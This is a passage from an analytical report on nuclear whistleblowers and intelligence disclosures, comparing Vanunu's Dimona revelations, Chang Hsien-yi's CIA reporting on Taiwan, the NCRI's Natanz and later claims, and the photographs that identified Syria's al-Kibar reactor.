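Vanunu also mentioned flows of up to 35 liters an hour, which would give about 36 kilograms, so the flow rate alone cannot establish the lower figure. The case for that figure depends on the reactor, because making 35 to 40 kilograms a year would have needed more uranium and more power than the original design could plausibly accommodate.

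Some of Vanunu's other remarks fit together surprisingly well. A report by American visitors to Dimona in 1961 lists fuel rods 3.56 centimeters thick, which implies about 8.5 tons of uranium in the reactor. Vanunu said the rods were two inches (roughly 5 centimeters) thick, which would double the load to about 17 tons. His figures for the solution imply 0.39 grams of plutonium per kilogram of uranium, so 20 kilograms of plutonium a year would require about 51 tons of uranium. He also said that each load of fuel stayed in the reactor for three months. With three loads a year, each would also weigh about 17 tons. Only a good reactor physicist could have invented details that agreed this well.

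The Sunday Times put the reactor's power at 150 megawatts, while the official figure was 26. A reactor of this type makes very roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so making 40 kilograms in 270 days of operation would require about 150 megawatts. The power figure may therefore have been derived from the plutonium figure, in which case it is not independent evidence for it. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin prefer 86 megawatts, but that is also uncertain because they had to assume that Israel could upgrade the cooling system, and satellite photographs from 1971 and 2021 show no new cooling towers.

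In their reconstruction, Dimona made 10 kilograms of plutonium a year until 1970 and 20 a year after that, for a total of 390 kilograms by the end of 1986, enough for 97 bombs at 4 kilograms each or 78 at 5 kilograms. On these figures, the bottom of the newspaper's range was close to the most Israel could have built, and the top was about twice that.

Plutonium output gives only an upper limit on the number of warheads, because a state need not use all of its plutonium in weapons. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin estimate that Dimona had produced 830 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 100, by 2020. That would be enough for 150 to 190 warheads, but independent estimates put the arsenal at 80 to 85.

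### What publication changed

Governments already knew about the reactor. Its director told the American visitors in 1961 that the design owed much to a French one and that it had three cooling loops of 13 megawatts each, enough for about 40 megawatts. American specialists later thought Israel had raised the power to about 70 megawatts in the early 1970s. In 1982 a French book described France's help. A retired American official told The Sunday Times that Israel had moved nuclear devices to airbases during the 1973 war, so some people in Washington had long believed that it had usable weapons.

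Vanunu showed the public the inside of the plant and the likely scale of the program, including work on materials for thermonuclear weapons. His photographs and transcripts circulated widely, so Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin could recheck his numbers 35 years later. But Israel kept its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. The reactor was still running in 2021, and the two academics had no new information about its characteristics since 1986.

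### Chang Hsien-yi's reports to the CIA

Chang was much more senior than Vanunu. He joined Taiwan's weapons project as an army captain in the 1960s, trained in the United States, and returned in 1977 to lead work on computer codes that simulated nuclear explosions. *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung's CNN interview with Chang, recounts how the CIA recruited him. He turned down a lunch invitation from an unidentified American in about 1969. In 1980 he agreed to talk, passed a lengthy lie-detector test and did occasional tasks, and in 1984 he became a regular informant.

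For the next four years he met a case officer called "Mark" every few months in safe houses around Taipei. He answered questions about new projects at his institute, checked information from other sources and photographed sensitive documents. The CIA could test him throughout that time while he still had access, whereas the newspaper had only a few weeks with a man who had already left his job.

US officials had suspected Taiwan long before 1988. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes how the Ford and Carter administrations kept pressing Taiwan to stop suspicious research and were never sure that it had. In April 1977 Taiwan accepted almost all the American demands. The State Department's *Editorial Note* says President Carter's national security adviser told him that Taiwan's nuclear institute had orders to end a heavy-water reactor project and close its "hot laboratory",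 a facility for handling highly radioactive material. According to the National Security Archive, the US embassy concluded a year later that Taiwan was still keeping the weapons option open.

Chang reported on the program's revival in the 1980s and was not the source of those early suspicions. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, concludes that he was not an American spy in the 1970s and that someone else probably was. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the chief of the general staff, ordered Chang's institute to reach the point where it could make weapons within three to six months. Taiwan was also secretly building a fairly large plant to separate plutonium, and it planned to carry the bomb inside a modified fuel tank on a fighter aircraft.

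Accounts differ on how much Chang added. On 24 March, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) summarized a *New York Times* report saying that Washington had learned of the secret plant from him. In the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, Chang said the Americans already had all the evidence and needed him only to corroborate it. Both accounts can be partly true, because by January 1988 that evidence included four years of his own reports. His testimony could explain those reports to Taiwan's leaders and make them harder to deny, but it could not independently confirm them.

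On 14 March the Los Angeles Times repeated reports in the Taipei press that Chang might have fled with confidential blueprints. Chang told the BBC that he took no documents with him. He did not need to take any, since he had been photographing them for the CIA for years.

### What the United States demanded and shut down

Chang flew out on 9 January 1988 on a false passport from the CIA. President Chiang Ching-kuo died four days later. The Reagan administration had feared that General Hau would seize power after Chiang's death and order a bomb, and it used the change of leadership to pressure the new president, Lee Teng-hui.

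The United States demanded that Taiwan close the research reactor and end all work that could lead to a weapon, including the separation plant. An American envoy, David Dean, brought a memorandum, and Lee signed it. *Nuclear Weapons in Taiwan*, a page from a Taiwanese advocacy group, quotes General Hau's published diary on the episode. Hau thought a few scientists might carry on unofficially, and asked, "do we have to kill these scientists before America will be put at ease?"

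Taiwan stopped building the separation plant and filled it with concrete, which took 50 trucks and most of the island's daily concrete production. Declassified State Department papers listed in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) show that officials were discussing the reactor's decommissioning in March and the shipment of its heavy water to the United States in May and June. By late 1988 the United States was no longer concerned, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019).

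Washington was already trying to make the reactor less dangerous before Chang defected, though closing it and the secret plant went much further. In 1982 the United States had agreed to remove the reactor's used fuel, which contained the plutonium Taiwan would have needed for a weapon. According to a State Department memo of March 1986, in the National Security Archive, about 2,000 spent rods were in storage and the reactor was discharging another 180 a year. The list of declassified papers includes several from 1986 and 1987 on converting the reactor.

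Taiwan gave way because it depended on the United States for arms, reactor fuel and ultimately protection against China. American officials had used that dependence before. In a cable released by the National Archives, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told President Chiang that research into separating isotopes with lasers had raised serious doubts about whether nuclear exports to Taiwan could continue. The 1977 agreement shows that this leverage could get results without Chang. But Taiwan resumed weapons work after that agreement, and Washington needed an insider to know what Taiwan was doing.

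It is less clear how close Taiwan was to a bomb. The BBC reported that it was one or two years away, although the separation plant was unfinished and much of the weapons work consisted of computer simulations and tests of explosives. Most of the public record comes from Chang and from Albright, who is also the main expert in Cheung's article, so these accounts are not independent. Ordeman (2023), in *Review Essay*, gave Albright and Stricker's book two stars out of five.

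### Telling the public or telling a government with leverage

Chang's private report helped to end Taiwan's weapons program, while Israel kept its arsenal after Vanunu's report was published. These outcomes do not show that Chang chose the better audience, because the two programs were at very different stages. Taiwan had to abandon an unfinished plant, whereas Israel would have had to give up weapons it had possessed for years.

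An insider who wants a program stopped also needs a foreign government that has leverage and is willing to use it. For Chang, that was the United States. Vanunu had no obvious equivalent, because American officials had known about Dimona since at least 1961 and Israel had kept building. If he had reported privately to them, they would probably have done nothing, and the public would have learned nothing.

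Secrecy probably also helped in Taiwan. China had threatened to use force if the island got nuclear weapons, and a newspaper exposé might have provoked a crisis before anyone could dismantle the plant. Taiwan's leaders could also retreat without admitting anything, and they kept denying that they had planned to make weapons. The affair became public only on 8 March, when two opposition legislators asked about Chang's disappearance, according to *Plan zur Herstellung nuklearer Waffen an CIA verraten?* (1988), a report in a German journal on China.

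The drawback is that Taiwan's people had no say in a decision about their own defense, and outsiders still cannot examine most of what Chang gave the CIA. Vanunu's evidence did much less to restrain a government, but anyone can check it and see where he was mistaken.

### Traitors or whistleblowers

Vanunu said he acted out of opposition to weapons of mass destruction. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage, while supporters abroad regard him as a whistleblower and have given him awards. "Whistleblower" fits him fairly well, because he told the public, including Israelis, and did not work for a foreign state.

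Chang has given several reasons for informing. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that he told an audience in Taipei he feared "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons". He has also cited the danger of a war with China and the Chernobyl accident of 1986. He had already been informing for two years when the accident happened, so it may have strengthened his resolve but cannot be why he started.

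Opinion in Taiwan is still divided. Wang Ting-yu, a legislator from a party that officially opposes nuclear weapons, told the BBC that betraying one's country "cannot be forgiven". Alexander Huang, a professor of strategic studies, called Chang a traitor and argued that the weapons would have been a useful bargaining tool with Beijing. Albright and Stricker call him a patriot and want Taiwan to recognize his heroism. Albright thinks a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely and could have led the United States to withdraw its support.

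Chang was a serving colonel who secretly worked for a foreign intelligence agency, which made him a defector regardless of his motives. But he also exposed that Taiwan had broken promises to the United States. Vanunu could not show that Israel had broken a treaty, because it had never signed one.

The newspaper's caution made Vanunu's story credible but also left him exposed. In Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam recalls that Vanunu spent nearly three weeks in London while the paper sought more verification, and that he became irritated with his minders and began taking walks alone. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was already following him, under orders to do nothing in Britain that might embarrass Margaret Thatcher's government. A Mossad agent he met in Leicester Square persuaded him to go with her to Rome, where Israeli agents drugged and abducted him before the article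 appeared. After a secret trial he received an 18-year sentence and spent nearly 12 of those years in solitary confinement.

The CIA planned Chang's escape far more carefully. His wife, Betty, took their three children to Japan the day before he left, thinking they were going on holiday to Tokyo Disneyland. A stranger there handed her a letter from her husband, in which he told her that he was a CIA spy and that she could never go home. The family lived in a safe house in Virginia before settling in Idaho, where Chang worked at a national laboratory until he retired. He avoided prison and the fate of Hussein Kamel, whom the regime had killed after he returned to Iraq. Taiwan's arrest warrant for Chang expired in 2000, but he has never gone back, and he did not see his parents again before they died.

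## The exile group's disclosure of Natanz in 2002

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), a political organization in exile, announced two hidden nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, on 14 August 2002. Unlike Mordechai Vanunu and Chang Hsien-yi, who had worked in the programs they exposed, the group relied on people it did not name. Both sites were real, and Natanz turned out to be an enrichment plant meant to hold more than 50,000 centrifuges. US intelligence had probably known about both sites for months, though the group often gets the credit for discovering them. However, the IAEA did not openly question Iran about them until the group had told the press.

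The NCRI is the political arm of the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an armed movement that wants to overthrow Iran's government. The US State Department listed both as terrorist organizations at the time (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). MEK fighters had attacked Iran from Saddam Hussein's Iraq, and The Christian Science Monitor's *One-on-one with Iran's opposition* reported that US forces later held some 3,800 of them there.

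### What the group said about Natanz and Arak

In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, the group's US spokesman, Jafarzadeh (2002), placed the first site near a village 40 kilometers southeast of Kashan. He said Iran was passing it off as a project to combat desertification, and that construction had begun two years earlier and was expected to finish in three months. By his account, the governor's office in Kashan had quarreled with Iran's atomic energy organization, which would give it no information about the project, and even the province's deputy governor had failed to get inside. Jafarzadeh also gave the Tehran street address of Kala Electric, a front company that handled equipment for the site.

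He said Iran had been building a heavy-water plant at Arak since 1996, beside a river because the plant needed a lot of water. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen. It lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium, which makes it useful to a state that wants plutonium.

The text of Jafarzadeh's remarks does not explain what Natanz was for. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported the next day that the group had called it a nuclear fuel production plant and research lab. In December the NCRI's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) repeated that the site would produce nuclear fuel for reactors. This description was partly true, since enrichment is one step in making most reactor fuel, but "fuel production" more naturally suggests a factory that turns uranium into fuel rods, which would be much less alarming. The Institute for Science and International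 Security studied satellite photographs that December and concluded that Natanz was probably a centrifuge plant. Its analyst Corey Hinderstein was the first to say so publicly.

The group's December paper gave much more physical detail. It described two underground halls of about 2.5 hectares each, 8 meters deep and protected by 2.5 meters of concrete. It said strong foundations inside would hold "the proper equipment" but never identified that equipment, so the group seems to have known very little about the process.

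### The dispute over who found the sites

Jafarzadeh credited the MEK's "Command Headquarters Inside Iran", and the group also claimed to have sources inside the government. The best evidence for these claims is that he reported details such as a quarrel with a governor's office, which a local official or building contractor could have known about but satellite images would not show. Such people might not have known what the halls would contain. President George W. Bush accepted the group's version in March 2005, saying that "a dissident group pointed it out to the world."

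Mark Hibbs, a journalist at the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel*, gave a different account on 23 December 2002, which Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) quotes at length. Western officials told Hibbs that US analysts had suspected for about a year, based on satellite imagery and information about purchases, that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. About six months before Hibbs's article appeared, the United States had given the IAEA the exact coordinates, and the agency had assigned a handful of staff to examine commercial satellite photographs of both sites.

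Several American officials supported this version. Kerr's *Exiles and Iran Intel* cites Secretary of State Colin Powell, who said in March 2003 that the United States had shared intelligence with the IAEA, and George Tenet, the CIA director, who called it "flat wrong" to say that the exiles' reports had surprised his agency. In 2005 intelligence sources told *Newsweek* that policymakers had received the same information in classified reports well before the group published it. But these officials all had the same reason to deny that a small exile group had learned of Natanz before they did.

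Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, is a better source. In December 2002 he confirmed to the Associated Press that the agency had received the information about six months earlier. The IAEA had held the coordinates for weeks before the press conference without publicly challenging Iran. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, put the American briefing nearly three months before the press conference. Goldschmidt was in charge of IAEA safeguards at the time and should have known whether it happened, but the paper describes it only as having "reportedly" taken place. Reuters (2003) reported that the IAEA had not been aware of the sites in August 2002, which contradicts ElBaradei's earlier statement.

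Most likely, US analysts began to suspect Natanz around the end of 2001, the US government told the IAEA in May or June 2002, and the NCRI told the public in August. The group may still have found the sites through its own people, without knowing that anyone else had.

### Whether an intelligence service used the group

Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control scholar who runs Arms Control Wonk, thinks someone leaked the American information to the NCRI at about the time Washington briefed the IAEA, and that the group then got the details wrong. He made this argument in 2006, and *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007) stressed that the group's press conference came only weeks after the briefing.

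The timing is suggestive, but Lewis has no direct evidence of a leak. He cites a book in which the journalist Ron Suskind reports that US intelligence recruited Urs Tinner in the 1990s. Tinner belonged to the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology. If Suskind is right, the recruitment helps explain how Washington knew that Iran wanted centrifuges, but not how the exiles learned about Natanz. The group's vague description of the plant could have come from a garbled leak or from an informant who had seen the construction site but not the plans. Lewis concedes that only declassified records would settle the question.

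The evidence that Israel was the source is weaker still. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence passed the information to the MEK, but names nobody with direct knowledge of this. Better evidence of a relationship comes from much later. Opinio Juris' *NBC* (2012) quotes an NBC News report in which US officials said that Israel's secret service had financed, trained and armed the MEK to kill Iranian nuclear scientists. This makes an earlier link more plausible, but does not show that Israel supplied the location of Natanz. The United States may also have worked with the group. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in Democracy Now!'s *Training Terrorists in Nevada* that American special forces trained MEK members from 2005.

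Forgers also invent stories about Israel and the MEK. Zilber (2019), in *Fake Tweets Put Israel in Bed with Iranian Exile ‘Terrorists’*, found that a report of a secret visit to Israel by the MEK's leader came from fake posts in a French diplomat's name.

An intelligence service would have had good reasons to release information through an exile group. It could make a site public without revealing the satellite or agent that found it, and could deny involvement if the information proved wrong. The group would gain prestige and so have little reason to reveal its source. This arrangement would risk circular reporting, because if the NCRI did receive American intelligence, its announcement could not corroborate what Washington already suspected.

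Iran's mission to the United Nations alleged in 2025 that the NCRI gives fabricated reports to Western intelligence services and takes them to the media once the services reject them (Iran International, *Iran rejects Fox News report on alleged nuclear site as 'fabricated'*, 2025).

### How publication led to inspections

The IAEA had received briefings about possible undeclared work in Iran since the early 1990s, according to Gerami and Goldschmidt, but it could not check them without access to the sites. The press conference allowed ElBaradei to raise the subject openly without revealing anything that a government had told him in confidence. In September 2002 he asked the head of Iran's atomic energy organization whether Iran was building the two plants "as reported in the media in August 2002". That phrase comes from the IAEA's June 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement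 in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, which does not mention the American coordinates.

Iran agreed to a visit in October, but it did not take place until 21 and 22 February 2003. Iran then declared two enrichment plants at Natanz. Workers had already installed more than 100 casings in the smaller one, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges.

Building these plants in secret did not in itself break Iran's safeguards agreement. Under the rules that then applied, Iran had to give the IAEA a new plant's design information 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and it did not have to declare a heavy-water plant at all. Iran first put uranium into a centrifuge at Natanz on 25 June 2003, according to the Arms Control Association, so the deadline would have been in late December 2002, four months after the press conference. Nobody can know whether Iran would have declared Natanz on time if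 the site had stayed secret. On 26 February 2003, Iran accepted a stricter rule that required it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one.

The breaches that the IAEA found that spring concerned 1.8 tons of uranium compounds that Iran had imported in 1991 without reporting them. Iran had turned some of the material into metal. The exiles did not supply this lead. The country that had sold the uranium confirmed the shipments after repeated questions from the IAEA.

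The group's information mattered more at Kala Electric, which the IAEA calls Kalaye Electric. On 20 February, the day before ElBaradei's visit began, the NCRI held another press conference. *Iran / Nuclear* (Baragona, 2003) reported the group's claim that an enrichment project near the town of Ab-Ali was registered as a watch factory. Reuters named the factory as Kala Electric. During the visit, IAEA officials asked about published information that the company's workshop in Tehran might have enriched uranium. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but said it had never tested a centrifuge with nuclear material anywhere.

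Inspectors wanted to take dust samples from surfaces in the workshop. Iran refused, arguing that only a state with an Additional Protocol in force had to allow this. It let inspectors into part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but they could not take samples until August. By then Iran had made what the IAEA called "considerable modification" to the workshop. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

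In June 2003 the IAEA told its Board of Governors that Iran had failed to meet its safeguards obligations, but the Board took more than two years to formally find Iran in non-compliance. Gerami and Goldschmidt attribute the delay partly to the lack of an agreed definition of non-compliance and partly to divisions over the war in Iraq. Meanwhile Iran agreed to an Additional Protocol and suspended enrichment, under pressure that The New York Review of Books traces partly to the NCRI's disclosures.

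The IAEA might have done all this without the press conference, since its staff were already studying photographs of the sites. Publication probably brought the confrontation forward and made it harder for Iran to delay inspectors quietly. Vanunu's disclosure of the plutonium plant at Dimona had a very different result, mainly because Israel, unlike Iran, had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the disclosure gave inspectors no right to enter the plant.

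### The group's record since Natanz

Kerr wrote in 2005 that the NCRI had been right once, and an IAEA official told him that none of its later reports had produced a smoking gun. Kerr's assessment seems too harsh. The group correctly linked Kala Electric to Natanz in August 2002 and to enrichment in February 2003, although the workshop that mattered was in Tehran, not Ab-Ali. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003) records that in May 2003 the group named two more enrichment sites, at Lashkar-Abad and the nearby village of Ramandeh. Iran later admitted that it had carried out laser enrichment experiments at Lashkar-Abad.

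The group also claims that in 2011 it exposed SPND, a defense ministry organization that Western governments associate with weapons research. NCRI-US's *NCRI to Expose Tehran’s New, Secret Nuclear Warhead Development Efforts* (2025) says that the IAEA later verified this and that the United States imposed sanctions on SPND. The Jewish Press also credits the group with exposing the underground enrichment plant at Fordow in December 2005, nearly four years before Western leaders announced it. How much credit the group deserves for this depends on whether it identified an enrichment plant or only suspicious tunnels.

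Checks did not support other claims by the group. Inspectors visited three locations at an industrial complex in Kolahdouz, western Tehran, that the NCRI had called a secret nuclear facility. They saw no work directly linked to enrichment, and their samples showed no sign of nuclear material. In November 2004 the group said that Iran was aiming to have a bomb by the middle of 2005, two years ahead of Israeli estimates. Iran denied the group's claim that Khan had given it some highly enriched uranium and a Chinese warhead design. SpaceWar's *Iran Two Years From Atom Bomb Opposition* reported the group's claim that Arak would produce 31 pounds of plutonium by 2007, but the reactor there was still under construction that year.

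The best-documented failure is "Lavizan-3", a supposed enrichment plant beneath the suburbs of Tehran. The NCRI announced it on 24 February 2015, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear program, and said the plant had used advanced centrifuges since 2008. Fox News described an elevator down to a 650-foot tunnel and four halls, and a smuggled photograph of a foot-thick, lead-lined door. The next day, Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that American officials already knew of the site but that nobody had shown it to be nuclear, according to The Washington Times (2015).

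In *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, Baxter (2015) compared the Lavizan-3 claim with a decade of satellite images. He found no electrical substation, no patches of melted snow where warm air might escape, no tunnel entrance for trucks and no sign that anyone had dug there since 2004. Lewis and a colleague also found a recent visitor to the site who said it made identity documents, as Iran maintained.

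These arguments vary in strength. The lack of a large substation is weak evidence against a small plant, because centrifuges need very little electricity. The undisturbed ground is much stronger evidence, because digging four underground halls would have produced a great deal of earth. The door also counts against the story. Uranium gives off mostly alpha radiation, which a few sheets of paper can stop, so a lead lining would have served little purpose.

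Nobody can calculate a reliable success rate, because many of the claims remain untested. In 2005 Jafarzadeh listed more than 20 allegations and said that for about half of them, the IAEA had either not investigated or had tried to and been refused by Iran, according to the Iran Policy Committee's *Press Conference with Patrick Clawson, Alireza Jafarzadeh, Paul Leventhal, and Raymond Tanter* (2005). By 2022 the group was claiming more than 100 revelations, most of which had supposedly appeared in IAEA reports, according to EU Reporter (2022). But a claim's appearance in an IAEA report does not make it true, since the failed search at Kolahdouz also appeared in one.

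### Claims from 2025 and 2026

The NCRI made three major nuclear claims in the first half of 2025. In January it said that SPND was developing nuclear warheads at the Shahrud missile site under cover of a space program, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Covertly Developing Nuclear Warheads to Be Placed on Missiles* (2025). In May it announced the "Rainbow Site", a compound of nearly 2,500 acres in Semnan province. It said the site used a chemical company as a front for extracting tritium, a form of hydrogen that can make a nuclear weapon much more powerful. On 10 June it described a "Kavir Plan" involving at least six weapons sites, according to Iran International's *Exiled opposition group says Iran hid nuclear weapons hub in desert*. The US government assessed at the time that Iran was not building nuclear weapons.

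Specialists doubted the tritium claim even though many of them distrust Iran. Andrea Stricker, a co-author of the book on Taiwan's nuclear program, told Lappin (2025, *Iranian uranium enrichment continues together with US talks*) that experts such as David Albright saw no signs of a tritium plant in the images. She advised caution about NCRI claims and noted that tritium has civilian uses, but she also thought that Iran was probably experimenting with technology useful for nuclear weapons.

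The Kavir Plan partly repeated earlier claims. Its list of sites included Shahrud, which the group had named in January, and Sorkheh Hesar, which it had announced in 2020, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iranian Opposition Group Reveals Secret Nuclear Site Near Tehran*. Repeating these allegations under a new name did not corroborate them.

In early 2026 Jafarzadeh said that Iran was quickly rebuilding what remained of its weapons program. Ventil's *Iran rebuilding nuclear program despite Trump talks, opposition figure claims* (2026) also quotes his claim that Iran had spent at least $2 trillion on nuclear capabilities, which he said was more than all its oil revenue since 1979. That figure is hard to believe as an estimate of direct spending. His claim that Iran is rebuilding is more plausible but hard to test while Iran restricts inspections. Ynetnews' *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026)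 reported in July that satellite images showed activity at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site that IAEA inspectors had never been allowed to visit. Activity there does not confirm the NCRI's claims about other places.

### Political aims and credibility

The NCRI is open about its political aims. NCRI-US's *NCRI to Reveal New Information on Iran Regime’s Terror Network* (2025) calls it a parliament-in-exile working for a democratic, secular and non-nuclear republic. According to a brochure from OIAC (2019), it has chosen a "president-elect", Maryam Rajavi, to oversee the transfer of power after the regime falls. In the 2000s it was also lobbying the United States and the European Union to take the MEK off their terrorist lists, and accurate disclosures made the group look more useful to them.

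The group's announcements have often coincided with diplomacy that it wanted to stop or toughen. In 2015 it demanded that talks continue only if the IAEA immediately inspected Lavizan-3. The tritium story appeared three days before a round of talks between Iran and the United States, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, mocked the "Very Scary Satellite Images". The timing is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but not to reject it, since the group would also time the release of accurate information for the most effect.

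The group's errors mostly make Iran look closer to a bomb than it was. The NCRI has been most reliable about places, companies and people, which inspectors can check, and least reliable about dates and weapons. A street address it supplied in 2003 was worth following up, but a government would have made a serious mistake by planning around its prediction that Iran would have a bomb by mid-2005.

Doubts about where the Natanz information came from also affect how much trust the group's later claims deserve. If the group found Natanz through its own network, that network once had excellent access and might have it again. If Lewis is right about a leak, the Natanz disclosure is little evidence of how good the group's own informants are, and they have to be judged on the later claims, which are much weaker.

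## The photographs that identified Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007

Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor near al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, when Israeli aircraft bombed the site on 6 September 2007. American and Israeli intelligence had suspected for years that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work, and American satellites had photographed the building. Analysts recognized it as a reactor only that spring, from a few dozen photographs that Israeli agents had copied from a Syrian official's computer. These photographs showed the inside of the building, whereas the exiles who announced Natanz had been unable to say what its underground halls would contain. But the photographs did not show what Syria wanted the reactor for, which was partly why the United States declined to attack it.

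### Why satellite images were not enough

US intelligence officials explained their reasoning to reporters seven months after the strike, in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). They traced contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrians to about 1997. By 2003 they thought the contacts were probably nuclear, but they did not know where any work was taking place. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region, so they searched satellite images and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates.

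According to Oleson (2019), in *The Destruction of Al-Kibar*, the discovery of Libya's nuclear program in December 2003 surprised Israel's intelligence chiefs. Two months later, Mossad analysts reported that Syria had a program too, though the agency's head, Meir Dagan, was skeptical. In spring 2004, the US National Security Agency noticed an unusual number of telephone calls between Pyongyang and al-Kibar.

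The building's exterior revealed little about its purpose. After finishing the main reactor hall, Syrian workers had added thin outer walls and a light false roof, which hid an outline resembling that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The only high-quality satellite images that American analysts could find in their archives showed the building after this change. The building also stood in a canyon, behind a bank of earth that blocked the view from below.

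Analysts searching for a reactor look for heavy electrical equipment, large ventilation systems and, above all, cooling systems. Al-Kibar had no power lines because Syria did not intend it to generate electricity. Pipes were to carry cooling water from the river up the canyon to an underground tank, and a separate pipeline was to return it to the river, so the reactor needed no cooling towers. Infrared sensors could not detect the reactor either, because a reactor that has never run gives off no heat.

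Some of the cooling system was visible from above, and analysts used it to rule out other uses for the site. The site had no turbines or fuel tanks for an oil-fired power station, and no pipes leading away for irrigation. But this did not prove that the building was a reactor. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, later called the building "enigmatic".

### Two accounts of the theft

*The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), a *New Yorker* article based on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, gives a fuller account. In the first days of March 2007, Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, was in Vienna for a meeting of the IAEA's board. While he was out, Mossad agents entered his residence there, copied the contents of his computer, including roughly three dozen color photographs, and left no trace. They were inside for less than an hour.

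Oleson notes that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* had earlier placed the theft in London, during a visit by Othman. A book extract in The Jerusalem Post describes the London theft in more detail but does not name the official. According to the extract, Israel's signals intelligence unit intercepted his hotel reservation in late 2006. Mossad agents then installed spyware on his laptop at the hotel and took construction plans, letters and "hundreds" of photographs.

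The accounts disagree about the city, the date and the number of photographs. There may have been two operations, but the timing suggests that the photographs that identified the reactor came from Vienna. On 15 February Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Turkey's prime minister to find out whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would open secret peace talks, which would have been odd if Mossad had already held pictures of Assad's reactor for two months. Dagan took the findings to Olmert on 8 March, and Israel told the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, on 18 April.

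Neither account is official. In 2008 the American officials would say only that they had "acquired" the photographs.

A defector may also have been involved. Ali Reza Asgari, a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards and a former deputy defense minister, disappeared in December 2006 or February 2007. Oleson, following *Der Spiegel*, writes that he apparently defected to the United States and confirmed that Syria had a nuclear weapons program, with North Korean help and Iranian money. The Jerusalem Post's extract puts Iran's spending at close to $2 billion. But in April 2008 the American officials said they knew of no nuclear connection between Iran and North Korea. If Asgari had told the CIA that Iran was paying for a North Korean reactor, the officials either did not believe him or withheld the information. He may have drawn attention to Syria, but no public evidence shows that he helped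 identify the building.

### Matching the inside of the building to the outside

The photographs covered several stages of construction. One showed the reactor vessel's steel liner before installation, with small water pipes around it to protect the surrounding concrete from heat and radiation. Another showed the liner in place. The most revealing photograph showed the top of the vessel before workers poured concrete around it, with vertical tubes for control rods and loading fuel. The tubes were arranged much like those in North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, which uses graphite to slow its neutrons and carbon dioxide gas to carry off heat. Only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years.

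Before relying on the photographs, analysts had to establish that they showed the building at al-Kibar and not some other reactor. They started from a crawlspace visible beside the reactor and worked through other photographs to a wall, its windows and a ventilation duct. They then found the same window, with the duct coming out of it, in the satellite images. The officials said that all the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. Analysts also used the features and dimensions in the photographs to build a three-dimensional computer model of the site.

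The CIA also relied on opinions from outside the agency. Makovsky reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, judged both sets of pictures valid, as did nuclear experts at the Department of Energy and one outside specialist. A "red team" that the CIA set up to challenge the finding concluded, "If it's not a nuclear reactor, then it's a fake nuclear reactor."

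On 10 October 2007, five weeks after Israel bombed the site, Syria blew up what was left of the building. The explosion stripped away the lighter structure and exposed the heavily reinforced concrete underneath. The reactor vessel, the shielded rooms for heat exchangers and a probable pool for used fuel were where the computer model had put them. This was much better corroboration of the photographs than the matching windows, because a skilled forger with satellite images might have put the windows in the right places but could not have known what the explosion would expose.

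The evidence of North Korea's role was weaker. A reporter at the briefing pointed out that the reactor resembled Britain's Calder Hall, a design that had been public for decades, so Syria might have copied it without help. The officials relied on other intelligence that senior staff from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001, that North Koreans had bought equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site in 2002, and that a cargo had gone from North Korea, probably to al-Kibar, in 2006.

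The officials also showed a photograph of Othman with Chon Chibu, who ran the fuel plant at Yongbyon. It was undated, but a car behind the two men had Syrian license plates. Makovsky writes that the stolen photographs showed North Korean workers at the reactor. But when a reporter asked for a picture of North Koreans there, the officials said they had nothing more compelling than the one of Chon.

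### High confidence in a reactor, low confidence in a weapons program

The agencies had given President George W. Bush four conclusions, and the officials explained how much evidence lay behind each.

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for about a decade | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterwards |
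| The reactor was for a nuclear weapons program | Low |

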